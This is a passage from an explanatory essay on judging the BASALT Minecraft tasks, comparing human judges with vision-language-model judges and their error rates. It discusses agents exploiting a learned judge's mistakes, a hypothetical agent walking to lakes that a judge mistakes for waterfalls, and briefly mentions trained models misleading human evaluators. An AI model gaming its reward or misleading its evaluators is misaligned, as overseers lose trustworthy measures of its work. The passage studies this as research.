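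In one written explanation of a verdict, which Milani and colleagues picked at random, the judge says that the left player couldn't even get up the side of a mountain, while the right player hadn't finished the task but at least seemed to know how to move around. The judge evidently thought better of the right player. This is a sensible way to rank two failures, but it means that an agent can gain rating points on the waterfall task just by walking well.

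### Caves, pens and houses

The organisers wrote different questions for each task, and the mix roughly shows how much of each task has a clear answer.

| Task | Yes-or-no questions | "Which player" questions | Draws in the overall verdict | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1 | 7 | 28% | 5.0 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | 2 | 4 | 31% | 4.9 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 6 | 4 | 44% | 5.3 minutes |
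| BuildVillageHouse | 1 | 7 | 44% | 6.3 minutes |

The cave task comes closest to having a yes-or-no answer. Judges said whether the player had found and entered a cave, and most of their other answers were about how well the player had searched, which can help diagnose a failure. GoUp struggled to find caves but was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have them, so Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was the weak point.

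In the pen task, judges checked whether the player had left the village unharmed, enclosed a space, put in at least two animals of the same type, kept other types out, included a gate and built next to a house. Even if a program could check all six conditions, the number met would make a poor reward. An empty pen with a gate beside a house, built without damage, meets four of them, and an agent that stands still meets one because it harms nothing.

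In the house task, by contrast, the only yes-or-no question is whether the player harmed the village, and an agent that does nothing passes it. The other questions are matters of degree, such as whether the structure looks like a house, whether it matches the style of the village and which of the two houses is more attractive. Milani and colleagues recommend using the random agent to check future judges' answers. It does well on avoiding harm because it does so little, but it should score poorly on everything else.

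The waterfall task lies between these. It is fairly clear whether there is a waterfall and whether the agent is looking at it, but if two players both manage that, the comparison is mostly a matter of taste.

### How easily people recognised success

BASALT relies on people being able to recognise a good attempt. If judges often can't decide between two videos, that may be a reason to doubt that they can. Judges called a draw in 80 percent of matches in 2021, but in 2022 the rate was 37 percent across all tasks and 31 percent for the waterfall task.

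A draw can be the right answer, though. If one agent walks in circles and the other gets stuck in a pond, neither has made a waterfall, and a judge who calls it a draw has understood the task. The pen and house tasks had the most draws in 2022, which suggests to Milani and colleagues that the agents were harder to tell apart on those tasks. The organisers also chose pairs to reduce the uncertainty in the ratings, which favours players of similar skill, so random pairs would probably have produced fewer draws.

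The fall in draws from 80 percent is difficult to interpret because several things changed at once. The agents were better, the judges were different, and the comparisons now included the two experts and the random agent. Choosing between an expert and a random agent is very easy. Having to explain each verdict in writing may also have discouraged draws. Nobody had the old judges watch the new videos, which would have helped to separate these causes.

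On the waterfall task, judges put both experts at the top and the random agent at the bottom, so they weren't guessing. This shows only that they could recognise large differences. Eight of the eleven listed teams scored between −0.32 and 0.43, and the verdicts are much weaker evidence of the order within that group.

A better test of whether people recognise success would be to show the same pair of videos to several judges and count how often they agree. The organisers' papers don't report such a figure. Without it, we can't separate pairs that were equally good from pairs on which people's tastes differ, which matters when the task is to make a beautiful waterfall.

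Discarding the 417 answers with poor reasons probably removed the worst judges' work, but this check can't detect someone who watches half of each video and then writes a sensible reason. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer and expected each to take 15 minutes. Workers took about five minutes, so they earned nearly $44 an hour and had a reason to be quick.

Judges spent just over six minutes on average comparing two house videos, although each attempt can last twelve. That is too short to watch two full-length videos at normal speed, even side by side. Judges may have skipped the dull parts, which does no harm if the player is only wandering about, but they could miss the player trampling a farm.

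Workers had to pass a test of their knowledge of Minecraft, not their taste. Its questions covered things like what a player can eat and which creatures are dangerous, and a worker needed to get only 65 percent of the checkboxes right. Judges could also watch example videos with explanations of what made them good. These probably made the verdicts more consistent, partly by teaching judges what the organisers considered a good waterfall.

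About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so at least a third of the verdicts came from them. The organisers didn't collect information on the judges' backgrounds. The ratings therefore reflect the tastes of these particular people, which other players may not share.

BEDD's demonstrations also have a success rate, which for waterfalls is 98 percent, the highest of the four tasks. Milani and colleagues counted a demonstration as successful if the player ended the attempt, whether or not a judge would have approved of the waterfall, and as unsuccessful if the player died or ran out of time.

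Most of these demonstrations are probably good, since the players were experienced and were paid to follow instructions. But the organisers didn't check all the recordings, and the ones they did check include both failures counted as successes and successes counted as failures. One cave recording counts as a success even though the player ended the attempt within two seconds of starting, probably by mistake. In several waterfall recordings, the player finished the waterfall but didn't press Escape. One of these players looked at it for three minutes until the time ran out, which counts as a failure.

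## When a model replaces the human judge

Milani and colleagues propose adding automated evaluation to the BASALT benchmark because human comparisons are too slow for testing every change to an agent. A program would give researchers quick feedback during development, and people would still make the final comparisons.

The natural candidate for such a program is a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes pictures and text as input. It can measure how well a video matches a description of the task, answer questions about a single attempt, or pick the better of two attempts.

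### Matching video to words

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, built a judge called MineCLIP from YouTube videos. Minecraft players often talk about what they are doing, so the researchers collected 640,000 snippets of video, each 16 seconds long, with the words spoken at the time. One network turns 16 frames of video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. The similarity of the two lists is the score *s*. Training raises the score of a snippet *V* and its own text *G* compared with the scores of mismatched texts. In its usual form, the loss is

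$$-\log \frac{e^{s(V,G)}}{\sum_{G'} e^{s(V,G')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The fraction is the choice formula again, with texts as the options. If the right text scores 5 and three wrong ones score 3 each, the fraction is 0.71, and training pushes it towards 1. Nobody has to judge any behaviour, because the players' commentary already links words to pictures.

Fan and colleagues trained each agent by giving it a sentence such as "shear a sheep" and using MineCLIP's score for its latest 16 frames as the reward. On eight tasks that the game could check, these agents did about as well overall as agents trained on hand-written rewards, but results varied a lot by task. The MineCLIP agents succeeded more often at hunting cows (84 percent against 48) and less often at shearing sheep (12 against 52). On all eight tasks, they received the game's own success signal in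 addition to MineCLIP's score.

On four other tasks, Fan and colleagues let MineCLIP score the agents that had trained on it. The agents had to find an ocean, find a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), dig a hole or lay a carpet. People first put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task, and MineCLIP sorted them almost perfectly. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed successes and false ones, were between 97 and 100 out of 100. But if an agent had learned to exploit a fault in MineCLIP, the same fault would have raised its score in the evaluation.

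MineCLIP did much worse in a later test. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it choose which of two observations was closer to a goal, such as milking a cow or fighting a spider. It was right between 39 and 56 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. An ocean or a carpet fills the screen with a distinctive texture, while progress towards milking a cow depends on small details. The test may be a little unfair, though, because it compared single observations and MineCLIP was designed for video.

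Other teams have used CLIP, the general picture-and-text model behind MineCLIP, to reward simulated robots. In 2023, for example, Juan Rocamonde and colleagues rewarded a robot according to how well a picture of it matched a sentence. Chen and colleagues call such scores noisy, fragile and very sensitive to how the sentence is phrased. When they tested CLIP on a robot opening a drawer, it chose the better picture only 7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. This suggests that the errors were systematic, and an agent that maximised the score could learn to keep the drawer shut.

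### Criteria, questions and comparisons

Newer vision-language models can follow instructions, so a researcher can tell them what to look for. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft benchmark with 3,452 basic tasks, uses GPT-4o in two steps. The model first writes criteria for the task under six headings, including progress, efficiency and creativity. It then receives one video frame for every 1.5 seconds, looks for evidence on each criterion and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

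Twenty expert players also compared pairs of attempts. On 236 pairs, GPT-4o's scores for task progress predicted the players' choices with an average F1 of 84, compared with 35 for MineCLIP. GPT-4o's F1 was 85 on building tasks and 62 on crafting tasks, which depend on small details. The paper's headline figure of 91.5 percent agreement is an average over all six headings. The test excluded every pair that the players had called a tie or "both bad". BASALT judges called a draw in 37 percent of their 2022 comparisons, so a model judging BASALT would face many such pairs.

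Zheng and colleagues also report how well people agree with one another, which the BASALT papers do not. When two people rated the same attempt for progress, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 between GPT-4o and people. For creativity, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.63. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. However, the ratings covered about 50 tasks of varying difficulty, so a judge that knew only which tasks were easy would also have achieved some correlation.

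Models can struggle to judge whether even a simple task has succeeded. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a model whether a robot arm had closed a faucet. It was right 42 percent of the time when it saw only the current picture, and 100 percent of the time when it also saw pictures of the start and of a finished attempt. If the arm was far from its position in the expert's video, the model recognised only 20 percent of the successes.

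Liu and colleagues work around this by generating a video of a successful attempt from each starting position. They consult the judge only if the robot gets close to the result in the video, and then show it the closest frame. In their tests on 12 simulated tasks, robots that learned from scratch did better with this method than with models that other teams had trained to estimate progress continuously. But a robot gets no success reward if it succeeds in a way that doesn't resemble the video. That is tolerable for a faucet, which looks much the same whenever it is closed, but less so for a beautiful waterfall, because two beautiful waterfalls may look very different.

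Chen and colleagues kept the 2017 training loop but replaced the human judge with a model. The model sees two frames and a written goal and picks the frame closer to the goal, and a reward model learns to predict its choices. They used single frames instead of clips because they consider models less reliable with several images or video. To recover some of the lost information, they trained a second reward model that compares the current frame with an earlier one. This helps when an agent has to run clockwise around a ring, where every position is equally good and only the direction of movement matters.

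The best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the right answer on 76 to 82 percent of the Minecraft pairs. Agents trained with the method milked cows in 95 percent of attempts, compared with 38 percent for agents trained with a detailed hand-written reward, but they beat spiders less often (85 percent compared with 99). These averages come from only three training runs per task. Still, they show that a judge can be wrong on roughly one pair in five and remain useful for training, at least on short tasks.

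The evidence on comparing longer attempts is mixed. *BrowserArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, had GPT-4o choose between two agents or call a tie on 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with people 68 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 79 percent when it had only the written log and fell to 48 percent when it had only the screen recordings, although it reported more confidence with the recordings alone. BASALT has no written log, so a model judge would have to rely on the recordings. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both date from 2024, and current models may well do better.

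Model judges do best when they have other evidence and many attempts to average over. In *GameAnything* (2026), a model judge used a rubric and records of play to score 40 games that six AI models had built. Its scores differed from people's by an average of 8.8 points out of 100, but it ranked the six models in the same order as people did. When other judge models rescored the same evidence, their rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, which means that two neighbouring models swapped places.

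### Who judges waterfalls now

No evaluation published since 2023 seems to have used human judges to compare a new agent with the players in BEDD, although Milani and colleagues released the recordings and the judging website for that purpose. Later papers on the 2022 entries, such as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* and *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, repeat the contest ratings.

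Some newer agents attempt the tasks. Zheng and colleagues include a waterfall task in their benchmark, and GPT-4o scored four agents' progress on it between 0.05 and 0.25, where 0 means very poor and 0.25 means poor. The most direct recent attempt is by Mirror, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Its developers reran several older agents in the 11 worlds of the 2022 contest and scored them all on written criteria. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

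| Task | Mirror | UniTeam | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The paper's abstract claims that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered task knowledge, but Mirror does so only on the cave task. GoUp's scripts tie with it on the waterfall task and win on the other two. The percentages are consistent with one attempt in each world, which would make 36 percent four waterfalls out of eleven. Mirror's developers also believe it is the first agent to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone, but Obsidian's 2021 agent, which had no script for the task, evidently succeeded at least sometimes.

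A pass mark can hide large differences in quality. GoUp's houses passed in 91 percent of attempts, nearly as often as houses built by people, but the human judges in 2022 had rated them far below the experts' houses.

Mirror is close to an idea the BASALT organisers sketched in 2021. They imagined training a model on captioned YouTube videos to predict the next frame, then training a policy to take actions that produce the predicted frames. The agent would then do each task when prompted with a suitable caption.

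Mirror has both of these parts. A video model trained on 2,946 hours of recorded play generates the next second or so of a successful attempt. A second network predicts which actions would produce it, the agent tries them, and the network learns from what happened. Most predictions are wrong at first, but each one still shows what some action does. Mirror achieved the results in the table with five hours of play in the game, without any reward or record of the demonstrators' key presses.

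Nobody appears to have solved the BASALT tasks with written prompts alone, although the organisers had hoped this would be possible. The developers adapted the video model to each BASALT task with videos of people doing it and used no written instructions. They tested written prompts separately on ten simple goals lasting about 30 seconds, such as chopping down a tree, and the agent succeeded in 64 percent of attempts. Three other agents that take written instructions never made a waterfall in the developers' tests.

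Much other work on Minecraft avoids the difficulty by choosing goals that code can check. *EviCraft* (2026) awards points for 22 survival milestones, such as having a certain item, which a program reads from the state of the game. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents build devices, and a script operates each device and checks what it does. When a model is the judge, the structures it assesses tend to be simple. *VoyagerVision* (2025) uses a model to decide from a screenshot whether an agent has built a structure such as a three-tier pyramid of planks.

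Other projects still use human judges, and their ratings show why a perfect score may be the wrong target. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), people judged attempts at tasks in the space game No Man's Sky without knowing that some of the players were human. Expert players passed 60 percent of the time and the agent 34 percent, partly because the judges were strict about unnecessary actions and may have disagreed about ambiguous tasks.

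### From clips to written answers

The 2017 method has had its largest effect on language models. Developers replaced the two clips with two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. BASALT's way of ranking finished agents also applies to language models. In *RAT* (2024), annotators compared language models' plans and creative writing in pairs, and TrueSkill turned the verdicts into ratings. Annotators could also answer "tie" or "both are bad", and the researchers counted either answer as a tie.

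Models now do some of this judging. A program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a long report is any good. For such open-ended tasks, *ArenaFlow* (2026) has a model compare two agents' answers using written criteria. The judge gives each answer marks out of ten for qualities such as relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity, names a winner or a tie, and identifies the steps that decided the outcome. If it identifies the right ones, training doesn't have to infer them from many comparisons, as the 2017 reward model had to.

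The reasons for using comparisons are the same as for the backflip, but a language model can already write before anyone compares its answers, whereas the Hopper began with random movements. No camera angle hides part of an essay from the judge, but the facts that would show it to be false are usually outside the text, which is how trained models came to mislead the human evaluators described earlier. Judging is also much slower, since checking a report properly can take a person hours.

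### A judge is also a reward

A model that can score waterfalls can serve as a reward function, because it assigns numbers to behaviour. One could object that the BASALT tasks then have a reward function after all, and that an agent trained on it will exploit it as the boat exploited its points.

The first part of the objection seems right to me. Shah had already made the same point, and the software for *MCU* lets researchers train agents on its scores. But no programmer had to define a beautiful waterfall to produce those scores. The judge's standards come from enormous amounts of human video, text and ratings. Hand-written code may still be unable to judge such tasks, and the practical question is how often the learned judge is wrong, and about what.

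Whether an agent exploits the judge's errors depends on what people use the judge for. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts at the waterfall task, an agent makes a waterfall in 100, ends up facing a natural lake in 20, and plainly fails in the rest. A judge that mistakes lakes for waterfalls is right about 980 of the attempts, or 98 percent. If somebody then trains the agent on the judge's verdicts, it might end 900 of its next 1,000 attempts at a lake, because walking to a lake is easier than building a waterfall. The same judge would then be wrong 90 percent of the time.

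Agreement with people on ordinary attempts is therefore weak evidence that a judge will remain reliable in training. As with BASALT's human judges, the danger is smaller when the judge only ranks finished agents. *GameAnything* found the right order in this situation, despite sizeable errors on single games.

To test training fairly, something other than the judge has to score the agents. Chen and colleagues could use the game itself to check whether an agent had milked a cow, and their agents did learn the tasks. When they used MineCLIP as the reward instead, agents succeeded in only 9 to 31 percent of attempts on the same four tasks. Liu and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates of progress can lead a robot to states that look plausible but aren't successful, as happened with the robot hand in front of the camera.

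Agents can exploit human judges too, as the example of that hand shows. But in the 2017 method, people's later comparisons could correct a reward model that scored lakes too highly. When a model is the judge, new comparisons correct the reward model only where its ratings differ from the judge's. If the judge mistakes lakes for waterfalls, collecting more comparisons reinforces the mistake.

Milani and colleagues require people to make the final comparisons, which would expose such a mistake, but only after training. With their recordings, researchers could also run a direct experiment on the waterfall task by training an agent on a model's verdicts and then having people compare its waterfalls with GoUp's and the experts'.
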